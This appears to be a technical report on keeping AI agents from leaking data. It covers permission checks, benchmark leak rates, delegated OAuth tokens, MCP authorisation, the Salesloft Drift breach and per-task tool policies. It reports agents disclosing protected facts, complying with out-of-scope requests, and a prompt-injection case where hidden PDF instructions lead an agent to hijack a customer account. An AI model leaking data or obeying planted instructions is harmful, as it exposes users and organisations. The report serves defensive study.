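Company search tools often work from an index. A program with broad access reads the shared drives, splits the documents into passages and stores them so that an agent can find them quickly. The original files have access control lists, but the passages may not. If they don't, an employee can ask an ordinary question and get an answer based on a file they don't have permission to open.

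The fix is to store each passage with a reference to its original file, and to check the asker's permission on that file before the passage enters the context window. Checking later is less reliable because the model can paraphrase a passage it has read, and a filter on the answer may not recognise the paraphrase. The check should also use the file's current permissions, because a copy made when the program built the index will be wrong for anyone who has since changed jobs.

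This check applies to the person asking, so it doesn't stop the agent from passing on documents that the asker may read but the recipient of the agent's message may not. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured that problem in simulated company work. Its 125 cases cover messages to superiors, staff, peers, other parts of the organisation and outsiders. In each case the agent searches the sender's mail, chats, calendar and meeting records, and finds entries that the task needs mixed with entries that would be improper to pass on, such as a negotiator's lowest acceptable price. There are normally four of each.

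A case counts as a violation if the agent's final message discloses any of the sensitive entries. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1's lower rate is less reassuring because it also conveyed only 53% of the information the task required, compared with 95% for Grok-3. GPT-5 conveyed 93% and committed violations in 27.8% of cases. All nine models are now old, but the test design shows that retrieval checks would not prevent these disclosures, because the sender was entitled to every document involved.

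An ordinary way of asking, listing the relevant sources, nearly doubled GPT-5's violation rate when the user didn't first remove the sensitive ones. The agent also conveyed less of the information it should have. Asking it to withhold sensitive information reduced the violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also reduced the share of required content it conveyed from 93% to 81%. Telling it to consider the roles of sender and recipient before acting gave a similar violation rate, 22.1%, and kept slightly more of the required content, 85%.

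### Information that travels with a tool call

Agents also disclose information in the arguments of a tool call, which many users never see. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, define a violation at that point. Writing d for an item of data and f for a field in the call, they require three things:

present(d, context) ∧ generated(d, f) ∧ ¬allow(s, d, p, r, f)

A violation occurs when an item is in the context window, the model puts it in a field, and the policy doesn't allow that combination of source s, item d, purpose p, recipient r and field f. Unlike Siu and colleagues' list of pairs, this rule includes the purpose. For example, a support agent may be allowed to use a customer's occupation to route a call but not to send it to a marketing service.

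Dong and colleagues gave five models an invented profile containing a person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to prepare a product offer. The task required none of these details, but the tool's form had fields for them. The researchers used six levels of pressure to fill in the fields, from empty fields alone to a memo presenting them as mandatory, and four levels of privacy policy. Each model was tested once under each combination, for a total of 120 sessions.

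The models copied at least one protected value in 60 sessions, and in those sessions they copied an average of 3.25 of the four values. The share of sessions with a disclosure ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 66.7% with no visible privacy rule and 26.7% with the strictest rule. Under the strictest rule, the three Claude models disclosed at least one value in 8 of 18 sessions, and the two DeepSeek models disclosed none.

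These figures are rough. Five of the six pressure levels include a request for at least some of the details, so the rates describe agents under pressure. The researchers could not read the tool call in 10 of Haiku's 24 sessions and counted those as no disclosure. Among the 14 they could read, Haiku disclosed something in 5, or 36%. The software captured every call locally and sent nothing. Even so, the results suggest removing any field the task doesn't need from the tool's form, which makes it harder for an agent to overshare.

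Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, AgentCIScope, with 936 whole tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate. The agent reads a background check while collecting the facts, then includes details from it in its message to the hiring manager. The researchers tested 12 agents, each combining a model with a framework (the software that runs the model's loop and tools).

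The agents completed 94% to 99% of the tasks. The share of tasks in which they leaked at least one protected item ranged from 32.5% (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) to 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework). Running each task five times and counting a leak in any run raised these rates by 4 to 19 percentage points, so one run without a leak is weak evidence that the next won't leak.

These aren't everyday rates either, because the researchers rewrote the instructions to encourage fuller answers, though never to ask for protected information, and kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked. The comparisons between kinds of information are more useful. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They seem to protect data that looks sensitive in any context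 much better than data that is sensitive only because of who receives it. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) found similar problems in agents that operate a user's personal applications. Of the 15 agents, 12 leaked in more than half of the scenarios.

### Memory kept between sessions

Saved memory separates information from the task that explained why the agent had it. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that sees an administrator's credentials while debugging a test system and later uses them for an unrelated check on the live one. The user may be the same person throughout, but the credentials are no longer limited to one task and one system. Siu and colleagues point out that most benchmarks cannot detect this because they clear the memory between tasks.

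Each user should at least have a separate memory, so that one person's facts don't reach another. This doesn't stop a fact from moving between parts of the same person's life. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *CIMemories*, to test for this problem with invented people who have more than 100 stored attributes each. Every attribute is necessary for some tasks but improper for others. A medical history, for example, would be improper in a loan application. *CIMemories* reports attribute-level violation rates of up to 69% for leading models. The results will be hard to reproduce because much of the released dataset lacks its labels, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026).

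An organisation can divide memory by purpose as well as by user, so that an assistant drafting a letter to a landlord cannot retrieve notes from a conversation about health. It should delete credentials and copied documents as soon as the task ends. It also has to delete any summaries made from that material, or the facts will remain in them.

However, deleting everything also removes past interactions that help an agent work out what its user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 300 scenarios in email, programming, project management and finance. The user first let the agent handle a certain kind of request from a named person, without saying what this excluded. In one version, the person made between one and ten legitimate requests and then one outside the agreed scope. In the other, the out-of-scope request came first.

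| Model | Carried out the out-of-scope request, no history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents carried out legitimate requests more than 90% of the time in both versions, so they had not simply become reluctant to act. History helped Claude most, but the other two still complied with about a quarter of the improper requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an outsider can also shape the history by sending early messages that make a later request look normal.

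These results conflict only if memory must be kept or deleted as a whole. The agent benefits from knowing what the user allowed, but it rarely needs the contents of the files it handled. An organisation can keep a short record of permissions, which the user can inspect and correct, and delete the rest. Better still, the record can state the limits, because an explicit boundary worked better in the mixed-request experiment than history did here, though the two tests used different scenarios.

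### One agent serving several people

When a conversation includes several people, every fact shared must be suitable for everyone who will read it. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a grid of N recipients by K private facts, where each cell is one fact reaching one recipient and a single improper cell among the N × K is a leak.

The researchers tested assistants that speak for one member of a team in a group chat, using 562 invented workplace conversations. The assistant had notes on its user that mixed private details with useful preferences. For instance, the notes might include a health condition and a wish to avoid late shifts, and a good answer would mention only the wish. To measure the effect of the group setting, they gave models the same material in two versions, one where a single person would read the reply and one where the group would. Both versions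 said who should not receive the sensitive information.

Six of the seven models leaked more in the group. The leak rate rose from 9.9% to 23.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 14.2% to 26.7% for GPT-5.5. Without such a warning, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of the group conversations. A strict privacy instruction cut that to 9.3%, but the share of useful answers fell from 82% to 66%.

Another approach is to give each person an agent that holds only that person's information and must ask the other agents for anything else. Gupta and colleagues compared this with a single agent shared by a whole team, in 265 scenarios such as assigning work or planning a hospital discharge. Every task could be completed without breaking a privacy norm. With the shared agent, eight models included an average of 36.8% of the facts they should have left out, counting a fact if it appeared in any of three runs. With separate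 agents, the average was 19.0%. But the separate agents gathered only about 57% of the facts they needed, compared with 96% for the shared agent, so some of the privacy gain came from passing on less of everything.

Adding memory restored much of the lost information but also created a new leak. In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol, each agent had a private memory store and could also write to a shared one. Depending on the privacy instruction, between 14.9% and 28.0% of restricted facts reached the wrong users without memory, and between 35.6% and 50.0% with it. The agents wrote information to the shared store that some of its readers weren't allowed to see. Separating agents therefore achieves little if they share a store, unless software checks who is allowed to read each entry.

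GPT-5.6 Sol, working as the single shared agent, almost never used personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%). But it used 35.7% of the private details attached to a relevant fact, such as the medical reason for an absence, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant to the decision but should have played no part in it. Reviewers who test an agent only with obviously irrelevant secrets will therefore underestimate how much it leaks.

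### A channel with three readers

The hardest everyday case is an agent that answers in a shared channel. Suppose Ruth from finance, Omar from sales and Ines, an outside designer, share a channel about a product launch. The agent can search four files.

| File | Ruth | Omar | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer contract | Yes | Yes | No |
| Budget | Yes | No | No |
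| Design drafts | No | Yes | Yes |

Ruth asks whether the launch can move from May to March without going over budget. In a common design, the agent uses the permissions of the person who asked, so it reads the plan, the contract and the budget, and gives a full answer. It has respected Ruth's permissions, but Omar and Ines can read the budget figures in the reply, and Ines can also read the contract terms.

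The alternative is to use only files that everyone in the channel may open. If P(i) is the set of files that person i may read, the agent may search

P(Ruth) ∩ P(Omar) ∩ P(Ines) = {project plan}

It can now say that the plan sets the launch for May and lists the remaining work, but it cannot say anything about cost, which was the question. The next table shows how each rule affects each possible asker.

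| Who asks | Files the agent may use under the asker's permissions | Improper disclosures this can cause | Files lost by using the intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Plan, contract, budget | Contract to Ines; budget to Omar and Ines | Contract, budget |
| Omar | Plan, contract, drafts | Contract to Ines; drafts to Ruth | Contract, drafts |
| Ines | Plan, drafts | Drafts to Ruth | Drafts |

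Only the intersection satisfies Siu and colleagues' definition, but it gets less useful as the channel grows, because each new reader can remove files from it and never add any. In a channel of fifty people, the staff handbook may be the only file the agent can still use. Channels also keep their history, so a person who joins next month can read today's answer. The software therefore has to compute the intersection over everyone who could later read the channel, or delete the agent's replies when someone with fewer permissions joins.

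File permissions are sometimes too coarse to settle what can be shared. Ruth may be entitled to tell the others "yes, we can afford March", even though they can't open the budget. But that decision is Ruth's, because the right to read a file doesn't include the right to publish it, and the agent can't know what she would choose to reveal.

A sensible arrangement is for the agent to answer in the channel from the intersection of the members' permissions and to send Ruth a private answer based on Ruth's own permissions. Ruth can then post as much of it as seems right. This adds a step, and the others may have to wait for an answer. The private answer must come from a separate session. Otherwise, the budget figures remain in the context window when the agent answers the next question in the channel. The public reply should not name the files it left out, because a document's title can reveal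 a lot.

In a channel where everyone has nearly the same access, the agent should by default use the intersection of the members' permissions, since this excludes little that any of them could read. Using the asker's permissions is safe only in a private conversation, or where the organisation has decided that all members may see whatever any one of them can read.

### One service serving several organisations

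A provider often runs one service for all its customers, and that service can reach all of their data. The software must restrict each request to the data of the organisation that made it. If it fails to do so, a customer's own permission settings offer no protection, because the mistake occurs after the data has reached the provider.

In May 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server that let customers connect AI agents to their projects and tasks. On 4 June it found a bug that could have exposed one organisation's data to the server's users in other organisations. Asana took the server offline, fixed the bug and restored the service on 17 June, after which customers had to reconnect. It said about 1,000 customers were affected. The bug was an error in Asana's own software and could expose data without an attacker or planted text.

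The boundary between customers could be crossed because the server had access to all of them. The usual protection is to take the organisation's identity from the verified access token, never from a value the agent supplies, and to use it to restrict access in both the server and the database. Stored results also need to be separated by customer, or one customer may receive an answer saved for another. Some providers keep a separate database or encryption key for each customer, which costs more but relies less on a single check.

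A customer can't install any of this, but it can limit what a fault at the provider might expose by connecting the agent through an account with access to only a few projects. It can also hold back sensitive projects while a connector is new, and ask whether the provider tests the service with two dummy organisations that each try to read the other's data.

### Whether more capable models leak less

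Evidence is mixed on whether better models will make these separations unnecessary. Fu and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-4.1 and found that the larger ones conveyed more of what the task needed but also leaked more. They note that CIMemories found the opposite, with violations falling as models grew. Ruzzetti and colleagues also found that small models did worst. Without a privacy instruction, five small open models leaked in 58% to 69% of group conversations, against 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% for GPT-5.5.

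Differences between the tests probably explain part of this. Fu and colleagues' agents search long documents such as meeting transcripts, and the researchers suggest that small models often avoid leaking a secret because they fail to notice it. CIMemories and MuPPET give the model the facts directly, so a small model cannot miss them, and its poorer judgement about what to share becomes visible. An agent doing real office work has to find the facts and judge which ones to share, and better models are better at both.

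A model can also judge correctly that a private fact shouldn't be shared and still share it. Ruzzetti and colleagues asked models separate questions about who was in the conversation, who already knew the private fact and whether it was proper to share. The small Llama models often lost track of the participants. The most capable models answered far more of the questions correctly but still leaked the fact in many of the same conversations. In Fu and colleagues' test, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort reduced violations only slightly. Training can also make leaks more likely. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model tuned to be more helpful may start volunteering stored details, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

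Newer results suggest differences between developers more than a general trend. In AgentCIScope, Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 in 49.4%, both in Claude Code. Yet Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which completed at least 98% of the tasks, leaked in roughly nine out of ten. In Gupta and colleagues' test of a single shared agent, Claude Fable 5.1 made the most correct decisions but used improper facts about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra (40.3% against 19.3%).

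Leakage also depends on the framework. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of AgentCIScope tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, 11 percentage points more than in Claude Code. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model and framework tested, and an organisation that changes either should run the test again.

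## Deciding whose authority the agent acts under

A permission check works only if the system that holds the data can identify whose permissions to check, and that depends on how the agent logs in. The agent can use the employee's login, a service account (an account that belongs to a program), or delegated authority, which identifies both the employee and the agent.

| The agent uses | What the target system sees | What the log shows | How escalation arises |
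|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's own login | The employee | The employee acted | The agent uses rights the task doesn't need, or uses them for someone else |
| A service account | The agent | The agent acted, for an unknown person | An employee gets something through the agent that the employee may not open |
| Delegated authority | The employee and the agent | The agent acted for the employee | The target checks only one of the two, or the agent misuses rights that both have |

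When an agent uses an employee's login, engineers call it impersonation, because the target system cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. Impersonation is easy to set up, and the agent cannot open anything that the employee cannot. But the agent can do everything the employee can, such as approving invoices or changing account settings, and the log will attribute all of it to the employee. This is a serious problem wherever a company may later have to prove who did something. NIST, the US standards agency, gives financial transactions and the sharing of health information as examples.

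An agent can also use one person's login to answer someone who shouldn't have that access. Okta, which sells identity software, retells a case from a white paper in which an agent in a shared channel uses a finance chief's login to answer a junior analyst, who learns what the executives earn.

A service account needs access to whatever any of its users might need, so its access tends to grow. The agent's software can check each employee's permissions before making a request, but a bug in that check can expose everything the account can open. Service accounts make more sense for work that no employee requests, such as a scheduled nightly stock report, because the company can limit the account to the files the report uses. Each agent should have its own account, or the log won't show which agent acted.

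### Why delegation should give the intersection

Suppose Tom, a buyer, may read 200 files, and the company's purchasing agent has a service account that may read 50,000. Of Tom's files, 180 are among the 50,000. The other 20 are personnel letters, which the company keeps away from all agents. If U is the set of files Tom may read and A is the set the agent may read, then

|U ∩ A| = 180

|U ∪ A| = 200 + 50,000 − 180 = 50,020

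The table shows what the agent could read while working for Tom.

| Design | Files within reach | Of these, closed to Tom | Of these, closed to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's own login | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| Service account | 50,000 | 49,820 | 0 |
| Delegation with the union | 50,020 | 49,820 | 20 |
| Delegation with the intersection | 180 | 0 | 0 |

Only the intersection of Tom's permissions and the agent's respects the limits on both; the union overrides them. Tom's limits reflect a decision about what he may know, and the agent's reflect a decision about what the company trusts this software to handle.

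Software can produce the union by accident, though few people would choose it. For example, an agent might hold Tom's credentials as well as its own, and retry with one set whenever a system refuses the other. It could then read all 50,020 files even though every access check worked correctly.

The intersection sometimes leaves out access that a legitimate request needs. Tom might need to know the company's total spending with a supplier but not be allowed to open other departments' orders. A separate tool that returns only the total would let Tom's agent answer him without seeing those orders.

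### How OAuth grants limited access

OAuth is the usual way to give a program limited access to someone's account without handing over the password. It involves the user, the program that wants access (the client), the service that holds the data, and an authorisation server, which checks the user's identity and issues access tokens. For Tom's agent, it works like this:

1. The client sends Tom's browser to the authorisation server, with a request that names the access it wants and the service it wants to use.
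2. Tom logs in there and sees a consent page. The client never receives the password.
3. If Tom agrees, the authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and uses a secret it created at the start to prove that it made the original request.
4. The client attaches the token to every request. The file service checks the token, then checks Tom's permission on the file.
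5. When the token expires, the client needs a new one. It may hold a refresh token, which gets new access tokens without asking Tom again.

The token has three main limits. Its scope lists the kinds of action it allows, such as reading files. Its audience is the service that should accept it. Its expiry is the time after which no service should accept it.

A token's scope can only narrow Tom's permissions, so a token for reading files won't open a file that Tom can't open. But scopes are often coarse, and a scope for reading files may cover all of Tom's files when the task needs only three. Tokens expire, but a client that holds a refresh token can keep its access long after the first token has expired. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, including anyone who steals them.

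### Naming the agent in the token

Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next service it has to call. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define how to request such a token, for either impersonation or delegation. The program sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the user, and may add an actor token, which represents the program itself. As Descope, another identity software company, explains, a subject token alone produces impersonation because the request contains no second identity. With both tokens, the authorisation server can issue one that names both parties. A simplified version for Tom's agent might look like this:

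```
{
  "sub":   "tom",
  "act":   { "sub": "purchasing-agent" },
  "aud":   "file-service",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp":   "10:15 today"
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is Tom, whose authority the agent is using, and the acting party (`act`) is the agent. The remaining fields are the audience, scope and expiry. A real token gives the expiry as a number and usually carries the issuer's signature, so that services can detect any alteration. Tom's original token can include a `may_act` field, which names the parties that may exchange the token. The authorisation server can then refuse a request from any other program.

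Either the file service or the authorisation server has to look up both parties' permissions and apply the intersection, because naming both parties in the token does not do this. A file service that reads `sub` and ignores `act` will let the agent open all 200 of Tom's files, even though the token is correct. A reviewer can test for this by asking the agent to open one of the 20 personnel letters, which should fail.

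Some systems cannot process the `act` field. For these, the next best option is to register each agent as a separate OAuth client, so that the authorisation server has a record of which program received the token. However, the client registration does not always identify the acting party, because one registered product may run many agents.

The audience field matters because any service that receives a token could try to use it elsewhere. Suppose Tom's agent sends a token to a calendar service. If the file service accepts the same token, anyone who controls or breaks into the calendar service can read Tom's files. If each service has its own token, the file service can reject the calendar's token by checking the audience field.

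### Where delegation goes wrong in MCP

MCP often adds an intermediary to this arrangement. The agent's software, the client, calls tools on an MCP server, which may call another company's service, such as a file store. Both connections need authorisation, and a badly designed server uses the same token for both.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this mistake token passthrough. The MCP server accepts a token without checking that the token was meant for it, then forwards the token to the file store. The file store's log may attribute the request to the wrong party, and the MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart. Request limits and monitoring can also fail if they depend on knowing who the token was for. Someone with a stolen token could use the server as a relay to extract data. To prevent this, the MCP server should reject any token that was not issued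 for it and get a separate token for the file store.

A different failure arises when an MCP server connects many client programs to an outside service under one client identity. The service treats them all as the same client, so if it has a record of Tom approving that client, it may skip the consent page when a different program requests access. A hostile program can then use the consent Tom gave to another program, which makes the MCP server a confused deputy.

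To prevent this, the MCP server must get Tom's consent for each new client before contacting the outside service. Its consent page must name the client, list the access requested and show where the tokens will go. The server must also record that the approval applies only to that client.

### What the newest MCP specification requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the newest version of the specification, dates from 28 July and forbids token passthrough. MCP servers "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens" than those meant for them. Specifications of this kind use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, which implementers can set aside if they have a good reason. The table separates the two and draws partly on the companion security page.

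| Matter | Required when a server supports authorisation | Recommended or left to implementers |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The client names the target server in its token requests, and the server rejects tokens meant for others | Whether the authorisation server can bind a token to one service |
| Scope | The client accepts the server's list of scopes for the current operation | Requesting only necessary scopes (recommended), and how finely to divide them |
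| Expiry | The server rejects expired tokens | Short-lived access tokens (recommended), and how short |
| Consent | A server that shares one fixed client identity gets consent for each client that registers automatically | The design of the authorisation server |
| Storage | Clients and servers store tokens securely | The method of storage |

The largest gap in MCP is that authorisation is optional, so a product can comply with the protocol and have no access control. Its authorisation rules also cover only connections over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use. A server that runs on the user's own machine usually takes its credentials from its environment, such as the settings of the program that started it. Anyone approving such a server has to find out what those credentials allow.

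Audience binding depends on a third party, the authorisation server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that it works "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". If the authorisation server does not record an audience, the MCP server must verify in another way that the token was meant for it, or reject the token.

Permissions can also build up during a task. When an agent needs access that its token lacks, the specification recommends that the client request a new token covering its earlier scopes as well as the new ones. This prevents the agent from losing access it still needs, but an agent that needed write access for one step may keep it for the rest of the task. If a server does not specify the scopes for a request, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. The list is supposed to contain only the minimum for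 basic use, but the server's operator decides what goes on it.

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the July version as a "decisive security-hardening pass" that followed confused-deputy failures and confusion over audiences. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes it more modestly, as six refinements that clarify how established OAuth practices apply to MCP. For example, a client must now check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response identifies it. The changes make some mistakes harder to make, but they do little for an organisation whose servers request broad scopes or whose tokens last for months.

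### Which agent identity standards are finished

The general methods for handling tokens are mostly adopted standards, while the proposals written specifically for agents are mostly drafts. Token exchange, for example, is a Proposed Standard of the IETF, the body that develops the internet's technical standards. That status means the IETF community has reviewed and approved it. MCP builds on OAuth 2.1, which the July specification still lists as an IETF draft.

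NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens in September. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise US agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines concern tokens in general.

NIST's work on agents is at a much earlier stage. In February, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In November, the NCCoE was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and had not settled the project's scope or decided whether to build a demonstration.

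NIST has also published its views in blog posts, which are not standards. In August, it argued that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. This is close to the delegated design above. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman counts more than 20 individual IETF drafts on agent identity and authorisation, along with three working groups. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it has no formal standing unless the IETF adopts it. In one such draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards don't give services a consistent way to represent the acting party, so companies invent their own. The draft proposes a common format with separate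 fields for the client's registration, the person who gives authorisation and the party that acts. The 30 April version was due to expire on 1 November.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, has so far contributed analysis. Its white paper by South, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025), covers delegated authority, agents that act for several users, and consent fatigue, where people approve so many requests that they stop reading them. In a response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes the paper as a call to action. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has also published a framework, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). Although it is labelled version 1.0, it is guidance rather than a standard.

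None of these bodies appears to have adopted a standard for agent identity, so buyers should be wary of a product that claims to meet "the" standard. They can learn more by asking whether the product supports token exchange with a named actor, and whether each service checks the token's audience.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, an intruder used stolen tokens to take data from hundreds of companies that had connected Drift to their systems. Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Customers commonly connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

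Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to investigate. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, Mandiant found that the intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June. The intruder also got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens there. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims. The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks.

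The tokens gave access to customer accounts, user details, sales records and support cases. The intruder then searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys that might open other systems. Support cases are a likely place to find these, because customers sometimes paste logs or credentials into them. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the stolen tokens went beyond Salesforce and covered hundreds of services that customers could connect to Salesloft's products, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

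Because the tokens were valid, the intruder did not need a flaw in Salesforce. The tokens were on Salesloft's side, although most customers probably thought of Drift as an approved app inside Salesforce, as SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out. Anyone who broke into Salesloft's cloud could therefore enter its customers' Salesforce accounts too.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began. Salesloft notified customers of a security issue that day and asked them to reconnect Drift, but according to Krebs on Security it did not disclose that anyone had stolen tokens. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email connection. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection, and Salesforce blocked Drift the same day. Google also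 advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised, which meant replacing credentials separately at each connected service.

The email thefts were much smaller because the grants were narrower. On 9 August, the intruder read mail from what Larsen and colleagues call "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Someone had specifically connected these accounts to Drift, and the intruder could not use the tokens to open any other mailbox in the same company.

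However, an intruder who steals all of a service's narrow tokens at once can still cause a large loss. Suppose an agent service stores tokens for 250 employees, each of whom can read 200 files that none of the others can. An intruder who steals them all can read 250 × 200 = 50,000 files, as many as the broad service account in Tom's company can. A company should therefore find out where a supplier keeps its tokens, as well as what each one allows.

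There is no sign that prompt injection or a mistake by the chatbot played a part in the theft. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder reached the tokens or why the company kept them in that environment. The case is relevant to agents because they also tend to hold standing access to many services, often so they can work while the user is away. Hartman describes a similar concentration of access in LiteLLM, software that holds companies' keys to many AI services. Attackers compromised it in March 2026 and took credentials affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities.

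Hartman has submitted an IETF draft for a credential broker, which would keep long-lived credentials away from agents. One component decides whether to approve a request, and another holds the credentials and issues a token that lasts for seconds or minutes. The agent must prove it has a particular cryptographic key each time it uses the token, so a thief cannot use the token without the key. The broker still concentrates credentials in one place, but breaking into the component that approves requests would not expose them.

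### When the identity is right and the action is wrong

Kale objects in SC Media that valid credentials do not show whether anyone asked for an action. The same objection applies to delegated authority. In Kale's example, a user asks for a summary of a PDF that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, changing a customer's email address to one an attacker controls and then triggering a password reset. Every check passes because the agent's credentials are short-lived and limited in scope, and the record of delegation is complete.

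Kale is right that identity controls cannot prevent this, but they do limit the damage. Planted text that misleads Tom's agent can expose at most 180 files through the file service, compared with 50,000 under the service account. Identity controls also let the log show that the agent made the change rather than Tom in person, though not whether Tom asked for it.

Kale proposes attaching a signed record of the user's request to every tool call. Software outside the model computes a digital fingerprint of the request, combines it with the operation the request calls for, and signs the result. Before acting, the tool checks the signature and compares the signed operation with the one it is about to perform. If the user asked for a summary but the call would change an email address, the tool would refuse.

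This should work well when a request clearly implies one operation, but many requests don't. If Tom asks the agent to deal with the morning's emails from suppliers, some software or person has to turn that into a list of permitted operations, a problem Ji and colleagues left to an oracle. If the list includes updating suppliers' details, an update prompted by a planted email with a false bank account number would still match the signed record.

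## Limiting permissions to the task

Several research systems try to produce the list of permitted operations, called a policy, that Kale's signed record depends on. A language model usually writes the policy from the user's request, and ordinary software checks every tool call against it. The agent's credentials still limit what it can reach, and the policy narrows that access to what the current task needs.

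### How a policy check works

When the model proposes a tool call, the check compares the tool's name and arguments with the policy before anything runs. It then runs the call, refuses it, or pauses for a person to decide. After a refusal, it usually returns an error identifying the rule the call broke, so that the model can look for another way to do the task.

Most policies use default deny, which means that the check blocks anything the policy does not mention, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain. Ordinary software does the checking because a language model would let some attempts through, as would the filters Willison distrusts.

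A policy check on tool calls cannot stop an agent from putting a false statement in its final answer, because that involves no tool call. It is also of little use for a tool that runs arbitrary code, since the argument is a whole program and the check would have to determine what the program does. Policy checks are more useful when an organisation gives the agent narrow tools, such as one that refunds a single order.

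### Fixed policies

A fixed policy applies the same rules to every task. This suits an agent with one job, but a general assistant may need a tool for one request that would be dangerous in the next. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that sends money. An agent needs it to "refund the person who sent me money last week", but the same call would be theft if the user had asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed policy must either allow the tool, which leaves the user who wanted a summary exposed, or forbid it, which makes the refund impossible.

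In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) compared Conseca, their system for writing a policy for each task, with two fixed policies. They ran an agent five times on each of 20 tasks involving files and email. They also planted an email asking for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Forwarding them was appropriate only if the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

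| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Stopped improper forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The strict policy failed every task because every task required the agent to write something. The comparison slightly favors Conseca, since a competent administrator would choose a policy between these two extremes. The forwarding result also comes from a single planted email.

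Fixed rules are still useful for limits that apply to every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an organisation set fixed rules that override the policy for each task, so that policy cannot lift a prohibition. Fixed permissions also override it, so a tool that the organisation explicitly allows stays available in every task. It is therefore safer to use fixed rules mainly for prohibitions.

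### Policies written for each request

In Conseca, a language model writes a new policy for each request. It reads the request, the tools' documentation and some "trusted context" chosen by the developer. In the prototype, this context included the users' names and email addresses, the date, and the names of files and folders. The agent can read everything, but the model that writes the policy does not see the contents of emails or files, so text planted there cannot change the policy.

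For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what pattern the arguments must match, and why. In one sample, a user, Alice, asks the agent to respond to urgent work emails. The policy allows messages only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting mail because the task does not involve deletion. The written reasons help a reviewer spot mistakes. For example, this policy would wrongly block a reply to an urgent email with the subject "Server down".

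Trusting more context makes policies more precise. If the policy writer knows the addresses of Alice's team, for example, it can limit messages to the team instead of the whole company. But each trusted item could carry text from an attacker. Even file names could, because a user who saves attachments may keep names that strangers chose.

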